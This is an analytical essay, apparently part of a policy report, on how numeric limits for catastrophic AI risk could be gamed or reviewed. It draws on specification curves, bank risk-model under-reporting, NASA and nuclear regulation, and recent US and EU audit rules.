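Critics can object that the list of specifications is itself a choice. Righetti's own combination gives the seventh highest estimate of the 72, because for four of the five choices he had already taken the option that gives the higher risk. Nearly all the alternatives on the list could only lower his result, so how the list was made partly explains why 58 of the 72 estimates are under 1%.

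Two analysts could extend the range of estimates in opposite directions. One might add a safeguard credit of 99% as a fourth option. The other might keep the original options but calculate each estimate twice, with and without an allowance of 0.5 percentage points for routes the model leaves out.

| List | Specifications | Under 1% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 81% | 56% | 10% |
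| With a 99% credit added | 96 | 85% | 67% | 24% |
| With an allowance of 0.5 points added | 144 | 68% | 28% | 5% |

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will draw up different lists of defensible choices and that their method won't end such debates, but they argue that it shows what a disagreement is about. If two analysts have similar lists but report different results, they have picked different points from the same curve. If their lists barely overlap, they disagree about which methods are valid and can argue about that directly. An analyst who reports a single estimate is also using a list, but it has only one entry and doesn't explain what was left out.

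Disagreement about which choices belong on the list sometimes doesn't affect the conclusion. Critics of the hurricane study said that it included the wrong storms and controlled for the wrong variables. Simonsohn and colleagues showed that even if those choices were right, changing almost any other arbitrary decision made the effect statistically insignificant. A reviewer could similarly accept all of a developer's contested assumptions, vary only the uncontested, arbitrary ones, and check whether the estimate stays under the limit.

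A second objection is that counting specifications treats them all as equally likely. Although 56% of the specifications put the risk under 0.5%, that doesn't mean there is a 56% chance that the risk is under 0.5%. Two-thirds of the specifications put the chance of an epidemic at 10% or 40%, the ends of Righetti's range, which he considers less likely than the middle. Nearly identical specifications also distort the count. If an analyst replaced the 90% credit with three options of 89%, 90% and 91%, the share under 0.5% would rise from 56% to 71%, though the risk would not have changed. This is why Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications.

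Analysts can assign weights to the choices, but people will disagree about the weights too. Suppose one reviewer assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to safeguard credits of 0, 50% and 90%, and another assigns 10%, 30% and 60%. With equal weights for all the other choices, the weighted share of estimates under 0.5% is 38% for the first reviewer and 73% for the second. The two reviewers disagree about how well the safeguards work, which further tests could help to settle.

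Averaging the results makes sense only across specifications that estimate the same quantity, and even then it requires weights. The mean of all 72 results is about 0.61%, but this is an estimate of neither total risk nor added risk, because half the specifications measure one and half measure the other.

The third objection is that a few weak options can make the range too wide to be useful. Adding the 99% credit lowers the smallest result to 0.0026% and increases the ratio of highest to lowest from 107 to about 1,070. Without the 90% credit, the ratio would be only 21. A developer that disliked a high estimate could add far-fetched options and then claim that nobody can say anything about the risk.

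One defence is to require a reason for every option. Short et al. (2026) observe in their guide to multiverse analysis that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. For safeguard credit, the reason might be a red-team test large enough to support the figure. An analyst can also publish the range with and without each disputed option, so that readers can see how much the option changes it.

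Eight choices with three options each make 6,561 specifications, which a computer can calculate in moments if changing an option only means changing a number. Righetti has published a web version of his model in which readers can enter their own assumptions, and a short program could run it through thousands of combinations. But other choices change the questions that experts have to answer. If an attack is divided into five steps instead of ten, experts have to make new estimates for all five, which can take weeks. Analysts will therefore tend to include the choices that are easiest to vary, and the curve will leave out much of the disagreement about how to build the model.

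## How easily a developer could come in under a limit

A developer could come in under a limit without taking the lowest defensible option for every modelling choice. Righetti's choices in the epidemic model give a total risk of 1.38% a year without safeguards. The table shows how few of the five choices have to change to bring that estimate under a limit.

| Limit | Changes needed | Example | Result |
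|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Leave the rate of attempts unchanged | 0.81% |
| 0.5% | 1 | Give safeguards a 90% credit | 0.29% |
| 0.5%, with no safeguard credit | 2 | Leave attempts unchanged and put the chance of an epidemic at 10% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 3 | Count only added risk, give a 90% credit and put the chance of an epidemic at 10% | 0.06% |

An analyst could defend each of these changes. In the last row, the developer still counts all three groups of people and still assumes that AI doubles attempts outside the PhD group, so it could truthfully claim to have made some cautious assumptions. But it couldn't pass this way if the regulator had set a limit on total risk.

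The number of choices needed depends on how much each one lowers the estimate. If the estimate is *k* times the limit and each choice multiplies it by *f*, the developer needs

n = log k / log(1/f)

choices, rounded up. For an estimate ten times the limit, that means four choices that each halve it, or seven that each lower it by 30%. SaferAI's ransomware scenario alone has ten quantities to estimate.

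A reviewer who examined the choices one at a time would find nothing wrong, but a pattern across all of them is easier to notice. Suppose that there are eight choices, each between an option that gives a lower risk estimate and one that gives a higher estimate, and that an analyst with no stake in the result is equally likely to take either. The analyst would take the lower option all eight times in only one estimate out of 256, but would take it at least three times in about 86% of estimates. A developer that could get under the limit by taking the lower option on only the three most influential choices therefore wouldn't stand out. Outsiders can look for a pattern only if the developer publishes its choices.

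### The incentive to produce a low estimate

Koessler and colleagues warn that limits may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A company that wants to release its model but can't change the limit afterwards has a reason to lower the estimate instead. They argue that risk estimation is so uncertain and subjective that a company could get the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility".

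They expect the link to be most obvious when the limit feeds directly into the decision to release a model, since everyone involved can see what a given estimate would mean for the release. The link is less clear, but still visible, if the company uses the limit only to help set capability thresholds.

There is little direct evidence from AI, because none of the twelve developers graded in 2025 had a numeric limit of this kind. But in other industries, companies have been allowed to calculate figures that determine how regulators treat them.

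### Banks that rate their own borrowers

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under Basel II, an international standard that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank can ask to use its own estimate of each borrower's probability of default. A lower estimate reduces the capital the bank must hold.

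In Germany, 45 of 1,603 banks chose this approach. Supervisors approved it one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans whose estimates set capital requirements and others whose estimates did not. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared the two groups, using loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

| | Estimate sets capital | Estimate doesn't set capital |
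|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Where risk estimates determined how much capital banks had to hold, borrowers were estimated to be safer but defaulted more often. Banks also charged these borrowers more interest, which suggests that the banks were aware of the risk.

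The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two banks at once, one under each set of rules. For the same firm in the same year, the estimated default rate was 22% to 29% lower when it was used to set the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this cut the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. They calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, or 76% more, if actual default rates had been used instead of the banks' estimates. The 2009 recession can't easily explain the shortfall, since the estimates that weren't used to set capital were about right or slightly too high in the same years.

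Supervisors had checked these models before approving them, and the approved models were even better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. A model can therefore rank risks well and still underestimate nearly all of them, which matters when a regulator compares its output with a fixed limit.

Behn and colleagues stress that their paper isn't about fraud or explicit manipulation. Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules, so a supervisor looking for figures that banks had revised downwards would have found little. The underestimation was worse for loans that banks issued after the reform, at banks that were short of capital, and under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more quantities themselves. It was smaller for the few firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps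 because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with that rating.

### Several banks, one loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used American data on 14,870 large loans, each made jointly by several banks. Fifteen banks reported their estimates for these loans between 2010 and 2013, and Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan.

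Banks with less capital reported lower risks. Their estimates differed from those of high-capital banks by as much as one percentage point, when the median estimate was only 0.7%. For a typical loan, a gap of that size could change risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs, by 33%.

The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it can't be fully explained by low-capital banks always being less cautious and seeing less danger everywhere. It was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. And low-capital banks' estimates were less closely related to the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks had.

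Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found the most for risky ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the formula that turns estimates into capital requirements. The findings could both be right if underreporting is larger in proportion for safe borrowers and larger in percentage points for risky ones. But because the same theory about motives can explain either result, neither result gives it much support.

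Much of the disagreement between banks also has no consistent direction. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013), Firestone and Rezende compared nine large American banks' estimates for shared loans and found wide differences, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. An estimate well below everyone else's is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the same company's estimates are repeatedly low.

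### Trading losses and later corrections

Banks also estimate how much they could lose by trading. They report a value at risk, a loss they expect to exceed only rarely, typically on one day in a hundred. A larger loss counts as a breach, so outsiders can check the figure within months.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, 2014) found that a bank had three times as many breaches in the quarter after its equity capital fell by one standard deviation. That figure comes from their first draft, and the abstract of the 2016 version gives only "substantially more". Turbulent markets could cause both the fall in capital and the breaches, so they used a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of reporting a low risk figure changes abruptly, and concluded that the incentive to under-report was at least partly responsible. Under-reporting was worst when the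 whole financial system was under strain.

Outsiders may not learn that a bank has changed its method. At the start of 2012, JP Morgan changed how it calculated value at risk for one of its units. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the bank didn't mention this in its 2011 annual report or in the results it filed on 13 April. Its chief executive disclosed the change on 10 May, on the call in which he revealed the unit's $2 billion loss.

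Banks' figures can also become more cautious. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared the default rates that European banks estimated for small and medium-sized companies with the actual rates. Between 2017 and 2024, the estimates were on average 1.5 times the actual rate, though the lowest tenth of banks estimated about half the actual rate or less. After allowing for the tendency of defaults to come in waves, Casellina and colleagues found that estimates were too low for about 3% of lending. This share had fallen in recent years, probably because banks had better data and added larger safety margins.

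Regulators can penalise a bank whose figures prove wrong. In 2025, after a quarter with unusually many breaches across large American banks, the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more capital against its trading, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

### Shuttle launches and reactor faults

Estimates within one organisation can differ far more than those of competing banks. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if management were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

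*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The engineers' estimate implied about a 22% chance of at least one loss by then, while management's implied about 1 in 4,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

NASA's managers held to a risk estimate a thousand times lower than their own engineers', and the public learned of the gap only after seven astronauts had died. An outsider given only an AI developer's official figure would likewise not know what its technical staff believe. NASA's managers weren't trying to get under a regulator's limit, however, so the case can't show how a limit affects an estimate.

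The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses numeric thresholds to rate serious faults at power stations. When inspectors find a fault, the commission estimates how much it raised the annual probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase of up to 1 in a million is green, up to 1 in 100,000 is white, up to 1 in 10,000 is yellow and anything higher is red. Worse colours bring more inspections, and the plant's owner can present its own calculation before the rating becomes final. In 2013, a lifting rig collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One and dropped a generator part weighing about 500 tons. The commission gave one of the two reactors a preliminary rating of red, but changed it to yellow after hearing from the owner.

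That change could well have been correct, since owners know their plants better than the regulator. Outsiders could see the change because the commission makes its own estimate and publishes both the preliminary and final ratings. A regulator that received only the developer's figure would have nothing to compare it with.

In an earlier dispute, the commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of 2001 and check for cracks around the tubes in the reactor's lid. The owner argued, partly with risk calculations, that the inspection could wait, and the commission agreed to a delay until February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The calculations had concerned cracked tubes, so they were little help in judging the danger from a hole in the lid.

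### How far these cases carry over to AI

The biggest difference is that banks can check their estimates against real outcomes. If a bank with 50,000 loans estimates a default rate of 1.8% a year, it expects 900 defaults, whereas a true rate of 2.5% would produce 1,250. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to bad luck if it lasted a few years. But suppose a developer estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year when the true risk is 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% at the estimated risk and 90% at the true risk, so ten such years would provide almost no evidence about which figure is better.

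Some parts of an AI estimate can be checked sooner, such as the number of attacks or how often people get past a safeguard. But there might never be an outcome to check the overall probability against, and even with defaults every year, the German estimates stayed too low for at least five years.

Researchers needed thousands of loans to find a bias of 22% to 29% in banks' risk estimates, which they couldn't have seen in a single loan. A developer might produce only a few risk estimates a year, each for a different model. Reviewers could ask several teams to estimate the risk of one model, much as Plosser and Santos compared several banks' estimates for one loan. But that comparison measures each bank against the others, so it can't detect a bias that all of them share. Behn and colleagues could detect a shared bias because they also knew how many borrowers defaulted.

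An AI risk estimate multiplies many numbers, so errors the size of the bias in German banks' estimates compound, even though one such error looks small next to the more than hundredfold range of the 72 specifications. If eight factors were each 25% too low, the result would be about a tenth of the correct value.

Banks and AI developers also have different incentives. A bank saves some capital with every reduction in its estimates, whereas a developer gains mainly when a lower estimate brings a model from above a limit to below it. With a limit of 0.1%, a developer would gain little from lowering an estimate of 0.02%, but a great deal from lowering one of 0.15% to below the limit. Bank capital rules are binding, and supervisors examine the models behind the estimates, while most limits for AI would be new or voluntary. A developer that set its own limit might feel less pressure to lower its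 estimates, because it could raise the limit instead, but it would also face less scrutiny. The evidence from banks therefore makes some bias plausible, but it does not show how large the bias would be.

### What developers have done with their own thresholds

AI developers already have thresholds based on capabilities, and they have both changed and enforced them. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of ASL-3, a stricter set of protections, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under them. The requirements no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process the model's weights. Anthropic published the change, and such insiders are very hard to stop.

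Anthropic had earlier dropped another commitment. According to Collman and colleagues, only Anthropic, of the five developers they reviewed, had promised to plan for a pause in training, including financially, and it removed that promise from a later version of its policy. Its 2026 rewrite went further and made some commitments depend on competitors. The previous version had put no number on acceptable risk, so outsiders could see that the commitments had changed but not how much more risk the new ones allowed.

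Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They note that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a lower standard. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which gives the law some force but also makes a precise promise riskier for a company than a vague one.

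Other decisions involved models close to a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that o3 hadn't reached its "High" level for biological risk, although it described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That month, o3 matched top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Three months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Anthropic likewise applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that they were necessary. When the evidence is this uncertain, a company has to decide whether to wait for proof that a model is dangerous before treating it as such. Both companies took the more cautious approach in the later decisions and acted without that proof.

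Developers don't always settle uncertain cases in their own commercial favour. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that this was its first model at that level. It limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These restrictions made the product less useful to some customers.

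The rating didn't prevent the release, which began two days later. OpenAI's framework allows release if the company judges its safeguards sufficient. To meet a numeric limit, OpenAI would have needed to quantify the risk those safeguards removed, and critics could have disputed that figure.

### The case for numeric limits

Thresholds stated in words involve most of the same choices as numeric ones. To decide whether a model gives novices "significant" help with a biological weapon, a company has to choose who counts as a novice, how long they may work, what to assume they could have done without the model, and how to treat the model's safeguards. It also has to decide what "significant" means. If a model raised the share of novices who succeed from 1% to 2%, analysts could disagree about whether its help was significant, because the rate had doubled but 98% still failed. They could reach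 either conclusion without writing down a number that others could check.

A capability test with a fixed pass mark leaves less room for interpretation, but someone still has to choose the questions, the pass mark and how hard to try to bring out the model's full abilities. A pass mark also doesn't show how much risk it allows. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company might therefore accept far more risk in one area than in another without noticing. If its threshold for hacking permitted a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe and its threshold for biology 0.01%, the company would see the difference only if it measured both risks in the same unit.

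Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Feynman could not have reported a thousandfold gap between NASA's engineers and managers if both had described the risk of losing a shuttle as "low". Researchers could measure the bias in German banks' estimates because the banks had to report a probability for each borrower, and readers could find the mislabelled parameter in Righetti's model because he had published his inputs. Collman and colleagues say that disagreement is "to some extent, the whole point" in response to the objection that people would dispute any figures AI developers published.

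The strongest evidence against this view also comes from banking. Behn and colleagues think simpler rules, which give banks less discretion, could work better than complex ones that supervisors struggle to enforce. Under the older German rules, a low risk estimate did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold, and banks' estimates showed no downward bias. By analogy, an AI regulator might do better with a few fixed tests than with a risk model that has dozens of contested inputs.

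But simple rules create their own problems. The first Basel agreement, of 1988, put loans into a few broad categories with a fixed capital charge for each, and critics soon objected that this encouraged banks to choose the riskiest loans in each category, since those paid more interest for the same capital. An AI developer that had to pass only a fixed set of tests could similarly add dangerous capabilities that the tests didn't cover and still pass.

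The advantage of numbers also depends on what the developer publishes. If it releases only the final figure, such as 0.08% a year against a limit of 0.1%, outsiders can't examine its modelling choices any better than if it had called the risk "low". They may also trust the figure more than the word, because it looks like a measurement.

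## Reviewing an estimate and narrowing the choices

A reviewer can test an estimate only if the developer shares the modelling choices behind it and the evidence for them. The table lists nine checks, which start with what the estimate means and move on to how the developer calculated it.

| Check | Ask for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and severity | The wording of the limit and a dated list of all models in service | The limit covers more models or smaller harms than the estimate |
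| Scenarios | Every scenario considered, with a reason for each exclusion | Nobody made even a rough estimate for the excluded ones |
| Unmodelled remainder | The allowance and the argument for its size | It is zero, or it shrinks whenever safeguards improve |
| Baseline | Its description, its date and a second result against a fixed baseline | It moves with each release by the developer or its rivals |
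| Conditional probabilities | The questions exactly as the experts saw them | Equally hard steps all have about the same probability |
| Panel | All invitations, refusals and withdrawals | The developer invited no known critics, or changed the panel after seeing answers |
| Pooling rule | Each expert's separate answers | Another common rule would reverse the verdict |
| Safeguard credit | The red team's instructions, size and raw results | The credit is a share of blocked requests, or the filters have changed since the test |
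| Earlier versions of the risk model | A dated log of versions, results and reasons for changes | A change without new evidence took the estimate below the limit |

Campos and colleagues want developers to record their methods, experts and list of scenarios. They would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the AI model, so a developer couldn't exclude a risk just because it is too hard to model.

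Developers will probably resist handing over the log of earlier versions more than anything else, and it may also be the most revealing document. A modelling choice that looks reasonable by itself looks less so if the log shows that the developer made it the day after an estimate came out above the limit. Stelling and colleagues argue for recording changes to safety policies, and their argument applies at least as strongly to a risk model.

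Some of these documents can't be public, because a detailed list of attack steps could help an attacker and experts may have answered on condition of anonymity. The developer can replace experts' names with codes and show the sensitive steps to a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### An estimate of 0.08% against a limit of 0.1%

Suppose that a developer may add at most 0.1% a year to the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, and submits this invented estimate for a new model:

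0.4 attempts a year × (10% − 6%) × 50% × (1 − 90%) = 0.08%

Attackers succeed 10% of the time with the new model's full help and 6% of the time with rivals' models, which are the baseline. Half of successful attacks become epidemics, and safeguards stop 90% of the attackers who would otherwise get the new model's help.

The estimate covers one model, but the developer has two older ones in service, so the reviewer has to find out whether the limit applies to all three together. The only scenario is the lone attacker. The developer left out small groups, reasoning that AI would help them less, but made no estimate for them. It also set the risk it did not model to zero, and any allowance above 0.02 percentage points would put the estimate over the limit.

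The baseline is inconsistent because the developer assumes that its own safeguards stop 90% of attackers but that its rivals' safeguards stop none. Suppose instead that the rivals' safeguards also stop 90%, and that the attackers they stop turn to an open-weight model and succeed 4% of the time. The baseline is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 6%, or 4.2%, and the estimate rises to about 0.12%.

The 10% is the product of four step probabilities of about 56% each. Such similar values suggest that the experts pictured the same average attacker at every step. Five of the twelve invited experts took part. They estimated 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.8 attempts a year, and the developer used the median, 0.4, rather than the mean, 0.6. If two of the seven who refused had taken part and answered 0.5 or more, the median would have been 0.5 and the estimate exactly 0.1%.

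The safeguard credit comes from a red team of 20 people, two of whom got past the safeguards. According to the log, an earlier version of the estimate counted four successes because it included two other people who had obtained incomplete answers. The developer reclassified those two as failures, which halved the estimate from 0.16% to 0.08%. That may have been right, but the reviewer should read the incomplete answers to check.

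The reviewer should also look for choices that made the estimate too high. Here the developer assumed that half of successful attacks become epidemics, while Righetti's central value is 20%.

| Choices changed | Estimate | Verdict at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080% | Pass |
| Rivals' safeguards also stop 90% | 0.116% | Fail |
| Mean number of attempts | 0.120% | Fail |
| Four red-team successes, so a credit of 80% | 0.160% | Fail |
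| All three, with 80% for rivals too | 0.336% | Fail |
| Only the chance of an epidemic, to 20% | 0.032% | Pass |
| All four | 0.134% | Fail |

This doesn't prove that the true risk is above the limit. The estimate can rise by only 25% before it exceeds the limit, and each of the three disputed choices raises it by more than that. The reviewer can therefore tell the developer which evidence would settle the matter. With the other inputs unchanged, the credit must be at least 87.5%. To support that at the 95% confidence level, the developer would need a red team of 23 people who all fail, or about 50 if two succeed.

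### Fixing scenarios, baselines and units

A regulator could settle much of this argument by making some of the choices. The Federal Reserve does this in its stress tests, which require large American banks to show they could survive the same imagined recession. An AI regulator could publish the scenarios, the baseline and the definition of the harm. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments could also supply inputs that companies are badly placed to estimate, such as how many malicious groups there are and how well they can use AI.

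The 72 versions of Righetti's estimate show roughly how much difference this would make. If a regulator requires estimates to report total risk, count all three groups of people and assume that AI doubles attempts outside the PhD group, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest falls from 107 to 19. If it also fixes the chance of an epidemic at 20%, the ratio falls to 4.7, and all of the remaining spread comes from the safeguard credit. The safeguard credit is a good choice to leave open because developers' safeguards differ.

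The ammonia study is less encouraging, because common assumptions did little to narrow the gap between teams where they had to guess. If a regulator fixes only the facts and definitions, most disputes about judgement will remain. It could also fix the judgements, but it would then have to get them right.

### When everyone is wrong together

Fixed assumptions can go out of date quickly. In early 2025, a criminal used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, with a person directing the work. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations by itself, as Jackson and colleagues recount. A standard scenario written between those cases might have assumed that the supply of skilled people limited the number of attacks.

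A mistake in a shared assumption also affects every estimate that uses it. If a regulator fixes the chance of an epidemic at 10% and the true value is 40%, every developer's estimate is a quarter of what it should be. Comparing the estimates wouldn't reveal this, because they would all agree.

Something similar happened to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies. From 2002, their regulator used a standard stress test to help set their capital requirements, with formulas written into regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had never updated the formulas for defaults, although the mortgage market was changing fast, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies were still passing the test in the spring of 2008, but the government had to take them over that September.

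A regulator could give each assumption an expiry date, after which developers can't use it until somebody has rechecked it. It could also name events that trigger an early review. Caputo and colleagues give as examples a skilled new group of attackers and a new jailbreaking technique. Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks make such updates easier because analysts can revise the probabilities as evidence arrives.

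None of this helps with an error that nobody has noticed. To guard against such errors, a regulator needs at least one estimate that doesn't use the standard assumptions, and it could apply the limit to whichever estimate is higher. Developers have little reason to volunteer a higher figure, so somebody else should produce that estimate.

### A regulator's own model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own risk model of every operating American power reactor. These models share a common structure and common data on equipment failures, so differences between two plants' results are less likely to come from different analysts' habits. In the Arkansas case, the commission used one of these models to produce its own figure to compare with the owner's.

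The models aren't completely independent, because the commission relies on owners for much of its information about each plant. They also need specialist staff. A reactor runs for decades, so a model of it stays useful for years with regular updates, but a developer may replace an AI system within months. A regulator could reduce the work by modelling scenarios instead of products. For example, it could keep one model of lone attackers and one of ransomware, and enter each new system's test results into them.

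A regulator would still need access to models and computing power. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the office of state senator Jerry McNerney, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A regulator that depended on free access would be in a weak position to reject a developer's estimate, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were biased. Caputo and colleagues also warn that close cooperation between governments and companies can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry.

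### A floor under the developer's figure

Banking supervisors responded to banks under-reporting their risk by limiting how far a bank's own models can lower its reported risk. Under the output floor in Basel III, the current international standard, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure from the supervisors' standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. The Basel Committee agreed the floor in 2017 and set it to reach the full 72.5% in 2028.

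An AI regulator could copy the rule. If its standard calculation gave 0.2% for the model in the example, the developer's 0.08% would count as 0.145%, which is over the limit. No model could pass unless the standard calculation gave less than about 0.14%.

The drawback is that a floor excludes good evidence as well as bad. Banks with unusually safe loans complain that the Basel floor makes them hold capital they don't need. An AI developer could likewise have excellent safeguards that the standard calculation leaves out. The problem could be worse than in banking, because careful estimates of AI risk can differ by far more than 27.5%, so a floor of 72.5% would leave the developer's own estimate with almost no effect on the result. A floor of 10% would leave the 0.08% in the example unchanged and still raise an estimate of 0.001%.

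A floor also requires a standard calculation that people trust, and nobody has one for catastrophic AI risk.

### Standards, peer review and stricter limits

Two American professional societies publish a joint standard for what a nuclear reactor risk model must contain, with detailed requirements on matters such as human error and failures with a common cause. Outside experts review a plant's model against the standard and list its shortcomings. When a plant's owner uses the model to support a request for a licence change, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers how well the model meets the standard.

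The evidence that peer review would work for AI is mixed. SaferAI's reviewer caught all the errors the team had planted, but peer ratings didn't explain the differences between the football analysts' results. Reviewers may be good at finding mistakes but unable to tell which of several competent analyses is closest to the truth. A standard written too early could also force everyone to use a poor method. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve AI developers a score of zero for involving internal auditors, so most of them lack even an internal version of such a review.

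A regulator could instead leave the method unchanged and apply the limit to a high percentile of the result. American reactor rules provide a precedent. An owner that uses realistic calculations to show that emergency cooling works must demonstrate with high probability, usually taken as 95%, that the fuel's metal casing stays below 2,200°F. Such a rule is very easy to write but, like any limit on a high percentile, it favours overconfident estimates.

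Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers whose size increases with the measurement error and the severity of the risk. If competent teams' estimates for a scenario typically differ threefold, a developer's estimate might have to be below a third of the limit. The 0.08% in the example would then fail, because the cutoff would be about 0.03%. A developer can't narrow the spread between independent teams by sounding confident, as it could with an expert's range, but paying several teams is expensive.

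A regulator could also require the whole specification curve. Safety regulation has no obvious precedent for this, and the main drawback is the amount of experts' time it would take. The curve would work better as a disclosure than as a test. If a model passed whenever 90% of specifications were under the limit, the developer could add cautious-looking variants of its favourite options until the model passed. Finally, developers can commit to a method before seeing any test results, which stops them from choosing one that gives a convenient answer.

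### What present rules let a reviewer see

As of October 2026, the European Union's code of practice comes closest to covering the assumptions of a risk model. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity. They report the results to the EU's AI Office and explain why they consider the risk acceptable. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying law were due to begin in August 2026. But the code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", and the public may see only a summary. An AI Office official could therefore carry out several of the nine checks on a company that chose to use numbers, but an outside researcher probably couldn't.

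Illinois has the strictest audit rule in the United States. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits don't start until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A large developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

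The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles auditors to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

The audit covers only the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to describe how it sets capability thresholds and to follow its own framework. It doesn't require the developer to give a probability or the auditor to check the assumptions behind one. If a developer committed in its framework to a particular way of choosing the baseline or pooling experts' answers, the auditor could check whether it had kept that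 commitment. A developer that made no specific commitments would be less likely to be found in breach.

The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might object to a published figure on that ground. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a low estimate built entirely from defensible choices could well be exempt.

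The Illinois law settles part of the choice of baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to argue that its model's answers add no risk. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't supply a baseline for a model that carries out an attack by itself.

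California's governor signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. One creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit the controls that state law requires. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars them from auditing their own work and makes them list any material gaps in the evidence they received. That list would help a reviewer find out whether the developer had withheld its version log. But the audit report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or require developers to hire an auditor.

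The other law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, which must have credible methods, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. What counts as credible for a risk estimate is still undecided. According to *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write standards, including criteria for whether a system's level of risk was appropriate given the severity and likelihood of harm. AI risk models lack a defined set of expectations, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective when there is one.

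President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as voluntary and listed internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among its terms (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, 2026). None of those terms requires the auditor to examine a risk estimate.

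A proposal that Anthropic published in June would come much closer. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes it at length. Outside evaluators would receive a developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. They would then publish a review of the report's analytical rigour and say whether they disagreed with its assessment of the overall level of risk. With that access, evaluators could work through all nine checks, provided the developer had kept the documents. But the proposal isn't law, and it would let a developer keep describing its level of risk as "low".
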